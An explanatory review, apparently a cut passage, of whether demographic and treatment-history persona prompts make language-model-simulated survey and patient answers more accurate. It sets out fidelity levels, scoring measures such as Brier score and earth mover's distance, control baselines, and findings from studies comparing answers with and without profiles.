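# Demographic and treatment-history personas in prompts: do they make simulated human answers more accurate?

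## What a demographic or clinical persona prompt is and what it is meant to do

A persona prompt tells a language model to answer as a described person. Researchers use such prompts to produce simulated questionnaire answers, either in place of answers from real people or as a rehearsal before asking them. In *Large Language Models’ Simulation of Patient Comprehension of Discharge Summaries*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a template that begins "You are a {age} {gender} with {education} level..." A program fills in the curly brackets, so that one version describes a 65-year-old woman with little schooling and another a 25-year-old man with a degree. The prompt then gives a discharge summary (the document a patient takes home from hospital), a question such as how clear the summary was, lettered options from "very clear" to "not clear at all", and an instruction to reply with only the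 letter, such as B.

That B is one simulated answer. Ma and colleagues ran every question ten times for each described person and compared the letter counts with the answers of real people from the same group. The profile is the set of attributes in the prompt, here age, gender and education. Asking the same model the same question without those attributes gives a no-profile baseline, which shows how the model answers when the prompt describes no particular person.

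### How a profile changes the answer

A language model takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next word or piece of a word. A persona prompt adds to that text without changing the model. The profile, the discharge summary and the question are all in one context, and any word in it can raise or lower the probability of what comes next. When the next thing in the text has to be an answer letter, the probabilities of A, B, C and so on serve as the model's answer.

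Suppose that without a profile the model gives "very clear" a probability of 30%, "fairly clear" 50%, "not very clear" 15% and "not clear at all" 5%. With "a low education level" in the prompt, the probabilities might be 10, 35, 35 and 20%. Software can then draw one option at random in those proportions, so that "fairly clear" comes up in roughly a third of the runs. With the temperature setting at 1.0, the value Ma and colleagues used, the draw follows the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures favour the most likely options more heavily.

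A researcher with access to the model's answer probabilities can also read them directly instead of sampling an answer. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, took the probabilities of the answer letters, excluded the option to refuse, and rescaled the rest to add up to one. This gives a full distribution from a single run, but it can be skewed because language models tend to favour certain letters or list positions regardless of what the options are. To avoid this, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, let models reply in free text and had a second model sort the replies into the survey's options. The sorting introduces its own errors. In a check of 200 replies, the second model agreed with a human annotator 74% of the time.

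In *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, Poonia and Jain (2025) studied how a persona word affects a model's answer. They gave models of one to three billion parameters multiple-choice exam questions under personas that differed by one word, such as "good student" and "bad student". They then copied the internal values of one component from one run into the other and measured how much the score of the correct answer changed. The earliest layers mattered, and so did a band of attention layers in the middle of the network (attention is the mechanism that carries information from one position in the text to another). They suggest that the early layers turn the persona word into a richer representation, which the middle layers use to choose an answer. The average effect was tiny, with personas with negative attributes lowering the probability of the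 correct answer by about 0.3 percentage points compared with positive ones. Because the study used small models and factual questions, it shows one way a persona can affect an answer, but not how strongly a profile affects an opinion or a symptom rating.

A persona affects the model's answers through associations in the training text. If people who write about poor schooling also tend to write about confusing medical letters, the model can learn that association, and the words "low education" will then make "not very clear" a more probable answer. The model can also learn links between a label and a political opinion, or between a diagnosis and poor sleep. Some of these associations match how the groups answer, while others reflect what people write about them, and nothing in the prompt separates the two.

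The model has no access to the person's own answer. Two 65-year-old women with the same schooling and the same number of doctor's visits produce the same prompt and therefore the same probabilities, so any difference between their simulated answers comes from random sampling. Even a perfect simulator could only reproduce the distribution of answers among people with that profile, unless the prompt also included something specific to the individual.

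### Base models and instruction-tuned models

A base model has learned only to continue text. An instruction-tuned model, such as the chat assistants most people use, has had further training to follow requests. The two need different persona prompts. Grief-Albert and colleagues gave base models the beginning of an interview in which the participant had already stated a party affiliation, and had the models write the participant's next reply. They told the instruction-tuned models to answer as a person with a certain attribute would.

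One study compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions, which are further trained to follow instructions, on 59 economic questions from a 2019 American survey. For the base version of Qwen3-14B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, about 26% of the simulated answers would have had to move to another option to match the human distribution. For the instruction-tuned version the figure was 46%, and the other two pairs differed in the same direction. Differences between groups were about 70% as large as in the human answers for the base models, and roughly twice as large for the instruction-tuned models.

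This is weaker support for base models than it sounds, because spreading the answers evenly over the four options, with no model at all, would have scored 27% on the same measure. The base models clearly beat that approach only on a second measure, which gives credit for landing on a neighbouring option. When Grief-Albert and colleagues asked for the group's percentages directly instead of individual answers, instruction-tuned models usually did better than base models, and Claude Opus 4.6, an instruction-tuned model from Anthropic, misplaced only 14%. An instruction-tuned model can therefore estimate a group's answers fairly well and still do badly at answering as its members one at a time, which is what a persona prompt requires. Companies do not release the base versions of their strongest models, so most health researchers have to use instruction-tuned ones.

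### What goes into a profile and what people do with the answers

Persona prompts most often include demographic attributes such as age, gender and ethnicity, and often add socioeconomic ones. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) built each profile from the record of a real American participant in the World Values Survey. They wrote separate clauses covering sex, age, education, employment, occupation, income, religion and ethnicity, and left out a clause when the record lacked that information. Clinical profiles add a care history, meaning earlier treatment, diagnoses, procedures or visits to doctors and emergency rooms. Ma and colleagues included how often the person saw a doctor and went to an emergency room.

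Persona prompts vary in wording as well as content. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 47 papers in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* and found that some prompts address the model directly ("You are a..."), some ask it to think of a person, and some use an interview. Prompts may state group membership in a plain description or a form-like entry ("a person of gender 'female'"), or signal it only through a name such as Ms. Hernandez. Lutz and colleagues suspected that plain labels would evoke stereotypes more readily than names, because the labels appear closer to generalisations about the group in the training text. Two studies that use identical profiles can therefore get different answers just because they word the prompts differently.

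The largest use of persona prompts is to create synthetic survey respondents, which stand in for members of the public in opinion polling, social science or market research. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes the marketing uses as mostly early-stage, such as pretesting questions and running pilot studies. It also cites a method that turns a model's free-text replies into ratings. In 57 surveys about personal-care products, this method reproduced people's ranking of the products by intention to buy at about 90% of the reliability that people show when asked twice.

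Simulated panels appeal to health care organisations because they answer in minutes. A hospital rewriting a patient leaflet would like to know whether readers with little schooling can follow it, but recruiting such readers for every revision takes time and money. If the simulated readers are caricatures, though, the hospital will revise the leaflet to suit the caricatures rather than real patients. Teachers and developers also use profiles to create simulated patients, so that trainee clinicians can practise taking a history or companies can test a health chatbot. Errors are harder to spot in these conversations than in questionnaire answers, because a simulated patient may sound plausible but report the wrong symptoms for someone of that age and history.

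### Silicon samples and the first large test

The idea took its present form with GPT-3, a base model that OpenAI released in 2020. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle and colleagues (2023) wrote short backstories from the records of real participants in American surveys, had GPT-3 continue them, and called the resulting answers "silicon samples". In the 2022 preprint, they argued that GPT-3's biases, a common complaint about such models, are fine-grained and follow demographic lines, so a suitable description should bring out the answers of the matching group. They called this property "algorithmic fidelity", meaning that the patterns linking ideas, attitudes and social background in the model mirror those in human groups. The silicon samples came close to the real groups on voting. Argyle and colleagues did not claim to simulate any specific individual.

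Santurkar and colleagues then tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs on 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center polls and compared their answers with those of 60 American groups. Without any profile, most models disagreed with the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans disagree on climate change. All the models poorly matched the opinions of some groups, including people over 65 and widowed people, which matters for anyone hoping to simulate patients.

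The persona test used 500 contentious questions and 22 groups. It supplied the group in three ways (as the answer to an earlier survey question, as a short biographical reply, and as an instruction to pretend) and counted whichever worked best on each question, which favored the models. Most models moved closer to the group in the prompt, but the gains were modest. They also tended to be about the same for all groups, so the groups that a model had matched worst remained the worst matched. One instruction-tuned model, text-davinci-003, often put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, as though every Democrat held the typical Democrat's view.

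Those models are long out of use. Newer ones have narrowed the gap in places but haven't closed it. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), silicon samples made with OpenAI's GPT 5.4 still diverged meaningfully from the human samples.

### Four levels of fidelity

Whether a simulation is accurate depends on what one compares. Suppose a hundred real women over 65 with little schooling and a hundred simulated ones rate the clarity of a discharge summary. Accuracy can mean that each simulated woman gives the same answer as her real counterpart. It can also mean that each option gets the same share of answers in both groups, even if the individual answers don't match. A third meaning is that the simulation reproduces differences between groups. If the real women rate the summary slightly less clear than real graduates do, the simulated women should rate it less clear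 than simulated graduates by the same amount. The fourth is that it reproduces within-group spread, or how much the women differ among themselves. Real people with the same profile disagree, so a simulation that gives all hundred women the most common answer loses that disagreement, even if the answer is well chosen.

Simulated answers that match human ones at one level may not match them at the next. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, simulated participants in a South Korean survey about Covid-19 misinformation and scored how well each could tell true claims from false. They compared asking for each rating separately, without examples, with asking for all 36 at once and including five real participants as examples. The second method reduced the distance between the simulated and human score distributions from 0.48 to 0.23, but it also lowered the correlation between simulated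 participants and their real counterparts from 0.31 to 0.18. *Population Fidelity* (2026) makes a similar point about groups, that a model can match the centre of a survey's answers and still get the variation within the population wrong.

A profile may therefore change the answers a great deal without improving them at the level that matters for the purpose. Sometimes the added words clearly help. *Answering the persona, not the person* cites a result from the European Social Survey, where naming the country raised the typical correlation between simulated and real country averages from about zero to 0.52. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, found little effect in Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023. The model's internal representations arranged demographic groups much as their real opinions do, at least for age, party, education and income. But replacing the whole identity in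 the prompt shifted the predicted answers by less than 2% of their error, and the prediction for one group was typically no closer to that group's real answers than to another group's.

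## How to tell added accuracy from stereotyped variation

Telling added accuracy from stereotyped differences requires a measure of how far the simulated answers are from the human ones and a comparison that isolates the profile's effect. In a hypothetical example, two groups, A and B, rate how worried they are about their health as 1 (not worried), 2 (somewhat worried) or 3 (very worried).

| Share choosing each option | 1 | 2 | 3 |
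|---|---|---|---|
| Real people in group A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Real people in group B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Model without a profile | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Model with profile A | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Model with profile B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |

Real people in group A are only slightly more worried than those in group B. Adding the profile to the prompt gets the direction of this difference right, but it makes most simulated members of A very worried and most simulated members of B not worried at all.

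### Scoring individual answers

The most direct measure is how often a simulated answer exactly matches the real person's. Taday Morocho and colleagues used both this measure and a score that gives partial credit for near misses. On their questions, choosing options at random would match 27% of the answers exactly and score 0.54 with partial credit. Their models scored 0.61 to 0.63 with partial credit, with or without profiles, which is only 0.07 to 0.09 above random choice.

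Exact matching also has the flaw of favouring a simulator that always gives the most common answer. Suppose a simulator drew its answers in exactly the real proportions for group A. Its answer would match that of a randomly chosen member of the group 38% of the time (0.2² + 0.5² + 0.3²), whereas a simulator that always answered "somewhat worried" would match 50% of the time.

The Brier score avoids this problem when the model's probabilities are available. For one person and one question it is

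Brier score = Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ)²

where pₖ is the probability the model gives to option k, and yₖ is 1 for the option the person chose and 0 for the others. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible score. The lowest expected score comes from stating the true probabilities, so a model gains nothing by overstating its confidence. In the example, stating the real shares for group A gives an average of 0.62. The model without a profile gets 0.64, and with the profile it gets 1.00. Giving each option a probability of one third would score 0.67, so the profile has made the predictions worse than a random guess.

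The 0.62 comes from disagreement among the people in group A, and a simulator that knows only their group cannot get below it. This floor differs between questions, so Brier scores are comparable only for the same people and questions. *Necessary for What?* (Wang, Shan and Ku, 2026) keeps both fixed and varies only the profile. If a researcher has only one sampled answer per person, the Brier score becomes twice the error rate, and a simulator again gains an advantage by always giving the most common answer.

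### Comparing whole distributions

For a group, the comparison is between the simulated shares p and the human shares q. Total variation distance is half the sum of the differences:

TVD = ½ Σₖ |pₖ − qₖ|

The total variation distance between the simulated and human answers is the share of simulated answers that would have to move to another option for the two distributions to match. For group A, this distance is 0.10 without the profile and 0.50 with it.

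Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two, m = ½(p + q):

JSD = ½ Σₖ pₖ log₂(pₖ/mₖ) + ½ Σₖ qₖ log₂(qₖ/mₖ)

An option with a share of zero contributes zero to its sum. With logarithms to base 2, the result runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that share no options. It stays finite even when the simulation never uses an option that some people chose, as often happens with language models. For group A, it rises from 0.02 to 0.23.

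Neither measure takes the order of the options into account. If everyone in a real group is "not worried", a simulation in which everyone is "somewhat worried" has a total variation distance of 1, and so does one in which everyone is "very worried". Earth mover's distance corrects this by counting how far the answers have to move as well as how many. For K ordered options it is

EMD = Σ |Pₖ − Qₖ|, summed over k = 1 to K − 1

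where Pₖ and Qₖ are cumulative shares, meaning the share of answers at option k or below. Real group A has cumulative shares of 0.2 and 0.7 at the first two options, and the model with profile A has 0 and 0.2. The differences are 0.2 and 0.5, so the distance is 0.7.

The longest possible distance is K − 1, when one distribution is entirely at the bottom of the scale and the other at the top. In Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, dividing by that maximum gives a similarity score from 0 to 1, and subtracting the score without the profile gives the profile's effect:

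s = 1 − EMD/(K − 1)

Δs = s(with profile) − s(without profile)

Both scores in Δs use the same human group as the reference. Otherwise, the change could come from switching to a group that is easier to match. In the example, s falls from 0.95 to 0.65 for group A (Δs = −0.30) and from 0.85 to 0.65 for group B (Δs = −0.20).

A positive Δs doesn't prove that the profile added knowledge about the group. If a model's answers are too low for everybody, any profile that pushes them up will improve the score. Occhipinti and colleagues found this when models rated the politeness of emails. The profiles often improved the match, but only 5 of 11 moved the ratings in the direction the group actually differed from the average person.

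The researchers detected stereotyped variation by comparing how far a profile moves the model's average rating with how far the group's average is from the average of all human raters. In the example, group A's average is 0.1 above the average for both groups combined, while profile A raises the model's average by 0.6. Group B's average is 0.1 below the combined average, while profile B lowers the model's average by 1.0.

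These ordinal measures only work when the answer options are ordered. A list of diagnoses has no order, and "don't know" has no natural place on a scale of worry. Taday Morocho and colleagues scored such answers only as right or wrong.

### Why matching the commonest answer hides lost spread

Modal error is the distance between the most common simulated answer and the most common human answer. Ma and colleagues averaged it across questions to compare simulated readers of discharge summaries with real ones. In the example, people in both groups choose option 2 most often. The model without a profile also gives option 2 most often, so its modal error is zero.

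But a simulation in which every person chooses option 2 has a modal error of zero too, even though half of the real people chose something else. Modal error depends only on which option is most common, so a simulation can lose any amount of disagreement without changing its modal error, as long as the same option stays first. If two options are almost tied, one or two people's answers can also change the modal error sharply. In Ma and colleagues' study, GPT-4.1 looked 0.63 points worse at simulating men than women on subjective questions by this measure, but the gap almost disappeared on a measure that used all the answers.

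That second measure was expected absolute distance, the average distance between a randomly drawn simulated answer and a randomly drawn human one. It has its own bias. A perfect copy of group A scores 0.74, because two people drawn from the group usually disagree somewhat. The simulation in which everyone chooses option 2 gets a better score, 0.50.

This is why a model can appear closer to a group than the group is to itself. On factual questions, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.76 against participants with less education, while two random halves of those participants scored 0.82 against each other. Narrower answers alone can lower this number, so the result isn't evidence that the model simulates them better than real people would. The problem affects the score s less when the human group is large, because a perfect copy then gets close to 1, but the simulation with no disagreement at all still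 gets 0.75.

Modal measures have one good use, which is to check whether a profile improved a model's s merely by reshaping a nearly flat distribution. Occhipinti and colleagues checked for this by also counting how often the model's most probable option was the most common human one, which doesn't depend on how concentrated the probabilities are.

### Measuring group differences and spread

A group difference on one option is the gap between two shares. Dividing the simulated gap by the human gap shows whether the model has made it too large or too small:

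Difference ratio = (p_A − p_B) / (q_A − q_B)

A ratio of 1 means the simulated gap between groups matches the human gap. A ratio between 0 and 1 means the model understated the gap, a ratio above 1 means it exaggerated it, and a negative ratio means it reversed it. In the example, the human gap on "very worried" is 10 percentage points (30% against 20%) and the simulated gap is 80 points, so the ratio is 8.

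When the human gap is close to zero, small errors cause large changes in the ratio. Wang and colleagues therefore kept only human gaps of at least 5 points whose 95% interval excluded zero, and reported the median ratio. They also reported the error in points, which is 70 in the example.

The spread within a group needs a separate ratio:

Variance ratio = variance of the simulated answers in a group / variance of the human answers in that group

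With the options numbered 1 to 3, the real answers in group A have a variance of 0.49. The model's variance is 0.36 without the profile and 0.16 with it, so the ratio of model variance to real variance falls from 0.73 to 0.33. A ratio of 1 would not show that the simulated answers are right. Group B's real answers also have a variance of 0.49, so a simulation that assigned group B's answers to group A would have a ratio of 1.

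Published ratios also differ in how researchers calculate them. Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, divided standard deviations, which would turn the 0.33 into 0.57, and they did so across the whole sample rather than within groups. In the example, that would hide the problem completely. With equal numbers in A and B, the pooled simulated answers have a variance of 0.80 against 0.50 for the real ones, because the profiles push the two groups to opposite ends of the scale. The population looks too varied while each group is too uniform. (The share of all variance that lies between groups can mislead as well, and the section on exaggerated and flattened differences takes that up.)

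An average over questions can also hide large differences in spread between them. For one model, gpt-oss, Ku and colleagues reported an average ratio of 0.85, but single questions ranged from 0.32 to 1.24. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* reports a more extreme result, with eight survey questions on which every simulated respondent gave the same answer.

Ordinary statistical models can also have low ratios. Ku and colleagues trained two on the same Taiwanese survey, with ratios of 0.38 and 0.72. Any method that picks the most likely answer for each person will usually produce less variety than the people themselves.

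With more than two groups, a model can produce the right amount of difference but between the wrong groups. *Population Fidelity* shows this with three imaginary models whose pooled answers match a survey perfectly. One gives every group the same answers, another exaggerates the differences, and the third produces differences of the right size between the wrong groups. The paper's framework scores accuracy within groups separately from the amount of difference between them. It also uses a rank correlation to test whether the pairs of groups that are furthest apart in the survey are also furthest apart in the model's answers. Because distances have no sign, this correlation would stay perfect if a model reversed every group difference, but the signed ratio would detect the reversal.

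All these measures score one question at a time. A simulated patient could report excellent health on one question and constant pain on the next, even if the distribution of answers to each question is correct. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) compares respondents' full sets of answers. In its main tests, every language model did worse than a baseline that drew each answer independently of the person's other answers.

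### Why reproducing a known group difference is a weak test

The measures for the example, side by side, show how much a correct direction can conceal.

| Measure | A, no profile | A, with profile | B, no profile | B, with profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score s (1 is best) | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Total variation distance | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
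| Average Brier score | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Modal error | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Variance ratio (1 is best) | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.33 |

Adding the profile makes the estimates for both groups less accurate. Yet a researcher who knew from earlier surveys that A worries more than B, and checked only whether the simulation agreed, would count it as a success. Without the profile, the model shows no difference between the groups and fails that check, although its error on the gap is only 10 points, compared with 70 with the profile.

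Wang and colleagues note that researchers often validate synthetic respondents this way, by checking for known links between demographic attributes and answers. Their rule counts a difference as reproduced if the simulated gap has the right sign, is at least 5 points wide and is statistically distinguishable from zero. The example would pass with enough respondents, so researchers also need to report the ratio and the error in points.

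Matching the direction of a well-known difference between groups is a weak test, because stereotypes are most likely to get the direction right. Random guessing would also get the direction of a single difference right half the time. The size of the gap and the spread within each group are much harder to get right from the group's label alone.

### Controls that isolate the profile

The no-profile baseline has to match the persona prompt in everything but the profile, including the model, question, options, settings and method of extracting an answer. Even then, the baseline can be closer to some groups than to others. In the example, the model without a profile is already closer to A than to B, so there is less room for profile A to help. Occhipinti and colleagues found that models without a profile tended to be closest to White and college-educated raters, so a large gain for another group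 can partly reflect a less accurate baseline for that group.

Random guessing is the minimum baseline for accuracy in predicting individuals' answers, and always choosing the most common answer is a tougher one. In Ku and colleagues' survey, the most common answer was right 46.6% of the time. A regression that used only demographic attributes reached 47.0%, so those attributes offered little that a language model could use to predict individuals' answers, at least on those questions.

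For a population's overall answers, asking the model directly for the percentages, without simulating people, also serves as a control. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (Doudkin, 2026) tested this on questions that allowed several answers. The direct estimates were off by 6.3 points on average, compared with 12.4 for panels of simulated people, and were more accurate in all nine comparisons. A panel that matches published totals may therefore show only that the model can estimate those totals or was trained on them. For three narrower groups with no published results, neither method was more accurate than simply using the national figures.

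Shuffling profiles tests whether it matters whose profile the model gets. Wang and colleagues gave each simulated respondent the full demographic record of another, randomly chosen person and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. If the shuffled profile helps as much as the person's own, the improvement comes from having some profile in the prompt rather than from information about that person. In their experiments this was largely true for population totals, but group comparisons got worse with shuffled profiles.

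Shuffling the group labels can also test whether the model relies on the label or on a person's earlier answers, when the prompt includes both. A researcher can sort the new simulated answers by the label shown in the prompt, and then by each person's real group. If the model relies entirely on the label, the gap between A and B will be as wide as before the shuffle when the answers are sorted by label, and will disappear when they are sorted by real group. If the model draws on the earlier answers, some of the gap will remain between the real groups.

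Wang and colleagues use the term "label-following" for cases where regrouping answers by label reveals more of the known differences, and they found it in both of their surveys. To check that the regrouping itself didn't create the differences, they did the same with answers from prompts without a profile, and almost no differences appeared.

The regrouping test is useful only if the prompt contains something besides the profile. With a profile alone, every simulated group difference must come from the label, so the test can only confirm that. Checking whether those differences are the right size still requires the ratio and the scores against human answers.

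Following the demographic labels doesn't prove that a model is stereotyping, either. Wang and colleagues trained a simple regression on other respondents' answers, using the same earlier answers and demographic attributes that the language models received. When they gave the regression shuffled profiles, it also followed the labels, as any method that has learned to use an attribute will. But it relied more on the person's earlier answers than the typical language model did, and with correct profiles it recovered far more of the real group differences.

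The regression thus shows how much information the inputs contain. If it can recover a difference from a profile and the language model cannot, the profile contains the necessary information but the model fails to use it. The regression must be trained on human answers to the same question, so it can be used to check only simulations of surveys that people have already taken.

The last of these controls is a split-half baseline, which shows how much two samples of the same kind of people differ by chance. Ma and colleagues split each human group into two random halves, measured the distance between them, and repeated this 200 times. If a simulation is much further from the group than the halves are from each other, it has a real error. The test is somewhat lenient because the halves are smaller than the full group, so they differ more than two full-sized samples would. In a very small group,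 they can differ so much that almost any simulation would pass.

*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) sets a similar limit using repeated samples of a third of the respondents. For individual answers, it also sets a lower bound by randomly shuffling the real answers among the respondents, which preserves the totals but removes any link between a person and an answer.

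### Sampling, temperature and the way of reading an answer

A single sampled answer gives little information about the probabilities behind it. Taday Morocho and colleagues sampled one answer per person for each question, and noted that they had not measured how much the results would vary between runs. Even with ten answers, as in Ma and colleagues' study, an option with a true probability of 5% will be missing about 60% of the time. Sampling more answers reduces this noise but can't correct a model's wrong probabilities.

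Generating more answers from the same prompts also does not add respondents. Doudkin's panels had up to 500 simulated people, but because each profile had only four attributes, there were only 57 to 120 different prompts, and repeated answers to the same prompt were almost identical. Treating the simulated people as independent typically made the margins of error less than half as wide as treating the prompts as the sample.

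Temperature changes the spread of answers. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales them to sum to one. At 0.3, the setting Taday Morocho and colleagues used, the example's no-profile answers of 10, 60 and 30% become roughly 0, 91 and 9%. Their variance drops from 0.36 to 0.08 with no change in the model, so a spread ratio means little without the temperature.

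However, raising the temperature doesn't reliably restore the missing variation. When Doudkin lowered the temperature for sampled answers from 1.0 to 0.2, to match the setting for stated probabilities, the difference between the two methods changed by only 0.2 points on average. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* found that language models covered the range of real respondents less well than a statistical baseline that preserves the correlations between answers, at every temperature tested.

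A model's preference for certain letters and positions can badly distort answers read directly from its probabilities. Ahnert and colleagues compared eight ways of getting an answer across 32 million simulated responses to political surveys. They reversed the options and switched between letters and full text, then measured how consistent the answers were, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 perfect agreement. For their largest models, using the probabilities of the first word or letter scored 0.27, while having the model write an answer restricted to the valid options scored 0.74. Asking the model to state a probability for each option worked best overall for matching the distribution of answers within a group.

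The method used to collect answers can determine whether an answer appears in the simulation at all. When picking from a list of life events, two of the five models Doudkin tested produced no one who had visited an emergency room, while 22% of real Americans in the survey had. When the same models stated a probability for each event, every event got a share above zero. That is partly automatic, since any number above zero counts, and a simulated person who states a 20% chance of an event may still never pick it. A fair test of a profile therefore uses one method throughout, because changing the method can easily have a larger effect than the profile.

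### Small human groups

Many of the groups for which simulation would be most useful have few people in the human data. Suppose the example's shares of 30% and 20% came from 50 people in each group. The 10-point gap would have a margin of error of about 17 points either way, so the data could not show that the groups differ. Each group would need roughly 140 people for the 95% interval to exclude zero. When the human gap is this uncertain, the ratio of the simulated gap to the human gap is almost meaningless.

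When a group is small, a large change from adding a profile can come from a stereotype or from chance. In Taday Morocho and colleagues' data, the largest changes tended to be in the smallest groups, one of which had only four farm owners. Wang and colleagues required at least 30 valid answers per group and an effective sample size of at least 20 after survey weighting. Ma and colleagues had only three participants who went to an emergency room at least monthly, and gave no score for that group.

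Small human samples bias the distance measures as well as making them noisy. If the human reference is a single person from group A, a perfect simulation of the group gets an average s of only 0.63, because one answer can't show how the group's answers vary. A simulation in which everyone chooses option 2 gets 0.75. Occhipinti and colleagues often had just one rating per text from Black and Asian raters, so they repeated their comparisons using one randomly chosen rating from every group. Many of the gaps between groups shrank, and a few reversed for base models, but instruction-tuned models still matched White raters more closely.

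## Experiments that ask the same question with and without a profile

How much a profile can improve predictions of individual answers depends on how closely its attributes are related to those answers. Hu and Collier (2024) measured this relationship in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, using ten datasets in which several people had rated the same texts, for example how toxic a social media comment was or how polite an email was. They fitted a regression that predicted each rating from the rater's attributes while letting each text have its own average. The attributes, which in some datasets included attitudes as well as demographics, explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variance in the ratings, and less than 10% in nine of the ten datasets.

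The share of variance explained, R², sets the best correlation that a prediction can reach and the error that remains:

Best correlation = √R²

Remaining error = √(1 − R²)

The remaining error is expressed as a fraction of the typical (root-mean-square) error from predicting the average answer for everybody. If R² is 0.10, the best possible correlation is 0.32 and the remaining error is 0.95, so perfect use of the profile would reduce the typical error by only 5%.

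| What people answered | Variance explained | Best correlation | Reduction in typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness of emails | 1.4% | 0.12 | 0.7% |
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments | 2.9% | 0.17 | 1.5% |
| Toxicity of comments (highest of the ten) | 10.6% | 0.33 | 5% |
| US presidential vote, 2012 | 71.9% | 0.85 | 47% |

Hu and Collier added the vote for comparison. The regression for the vote included political attitudes and behaviour, which have become highly predictive of how Americans vote.

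The ceiling is a little higher for a questionnaire than these figures suggest. Much of the variance in the ratings comes from differences between the texts, but everyone answers the same questions in a questionnaire. Leaving out the variance between texts raises the highest share to about 15%, which would allow a correlation of 0.38 and reduce the error by 8%. The regression also added up the effects of the attributes without letting them interact, so a more flexible method might explain more of the variance.

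In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, on ratings by 2,614 Americans in five tasks. Some versions saw only the text, while others also saw the rater's age, gender, race and education. The attributes barely improved predictions for raters who were not in the training data. They did help with new texts when the model had already seen other ratings by the same people, but mostly for raters whose combination of attributes was unique. There was no consistent gain for common combinations. The model had apparently learned to use rare profiles to identify individual raters. Giving it an identification number for each rater worked much better than giving it the attributes.

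The ceiling limits how much knowing the group can improve a prediction that is already right on average. Correcting a model whose answers are too high or too low for everybody can improve accuracy by more than that.

### Many changed answers, few extra correct ones

*Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness* (Beck, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) was the first large comparison. It tested 17 instruction-tuned models on text classification tasks, such as judging toxicity, hate speech and sentiment, with and without a profile of gender, race, age, education and political affiliation. The profile could change many answers, more than 80% in the most extreme case, the small model Dolly-V2. But the models whose answers changed most did not become more accurate than the others.

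Two of the seven datasets recorded the raters' own attributes, so Beck and colleagues could test whether a rater's profile helped predict that rater's answers. With the profile, the accuracy of InstructGPT, an early instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, rose from 43% to 44% on toxicity and from 34% to 37% on sentiment. OPT-IML, an open model from Meta, gained 3 points on toxicity and 4 on sentiment. Random guessing would have scored about 20%.

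The largest reported gain, 8 points, comes from a different comparison, between the model's majority answer for each text across several profiles and its single answer without a profile. Some of that gain may come from the voting. In the same comparison, profiles usually made the models worse at stance detection (deciding whether a text supports or opposes something). On news about global warming, for instance, InstructGPT's score fell from 72% to 69%.

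In Hu and Collier's own test of six models from 2023, adding the rater's attributes reduced the average error by 0.05 to 0.22 points on three tasks with five-point scales. On two of the three, however, the predictions explained slightly less of the variation in the real ratings than they did without the attributes. One would expect this if the profile had moved the predicted ratings to a better overall level without helping the model tell raters apart.

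The results for individual models fit that reading. Llama-2-70b, a base model, had a large average error on one set of toxicity ratings, which fell from 1.70 points without a profile to 0.91 with one. GPT-4, the most accurate model overall, had a slightly larger average error with a profile on all three tasks.

For survey questions, the closest test is by Taday Morocho and colleagues, who used the World Values Survey records described earlier. They had two open models answer 31 questions on behalf of more than 2,300 Americans, once with up to eight attributes in the prompt and once with none. That gave over 70,000 respondent-question pairs.

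| | Llama-2-13B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact matches without a profile | 37.0% | 39.1% |
| Exact matches with a profile | 36.6% | 39.8% |
| Partial-credit score without a profile | 0.621 | 0.627 |
| Partial-credit score with a profile | 0.612 | 0.627 |

None of these overall differences was statistically significant. The paper's breakdown by group shows few significant losses, although its abstract reports them in many cases. The clearest loss was among people who had never had a job, for whom Llama-2's exact matches fell from 39% to 31%.

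The profile made little difference on most questions, and the largest changes came from a handful of them. On the question about confidence in the United Nations, both models matched more answers exactly with the profile, but only Qwen3 also improved on the partial-credit score. Llama-2's misses were as far off as before or further, which a count of exact matches would not show.

These models are small, with 13 and 4 billion parameters, and Llama 2 dates from 2023. The results are therefore good evidence about cheap models that a researcher can run locally, but weak evidence about the largest models of 2026. Sampling only one answer per person and question adds little noise to the overall averages, because there are so many answers, but it makes the scores for small groups unreliable.

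### Corrections that have little to do with the group

Occhipinti and colleagues tested a wider range of models, 23 open ones with 4 to 70 billion parameters, of which 11 were base models and 12 were instruction-tuned. The models rated how offensive Reddit comments were, how polite workplace emails were and how intimate tweets were. The researchers compared these ratings with 43,402 ratings by 971 people, using the similarity score s introduced earlier. On a five-point scale, s drops by 0.01 if 4% of the answers move one option further from the human ones.

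Profiles improved 10 of the 11 base models, by 0.014 on average. The gain was larger, 0.032, on the check of the most common answers, so it did not come only from reshaping a flat distribution. Among the instruction-tuned models, profiles improved five, worsened five and left two unchanged, and the average effect was close to zero.

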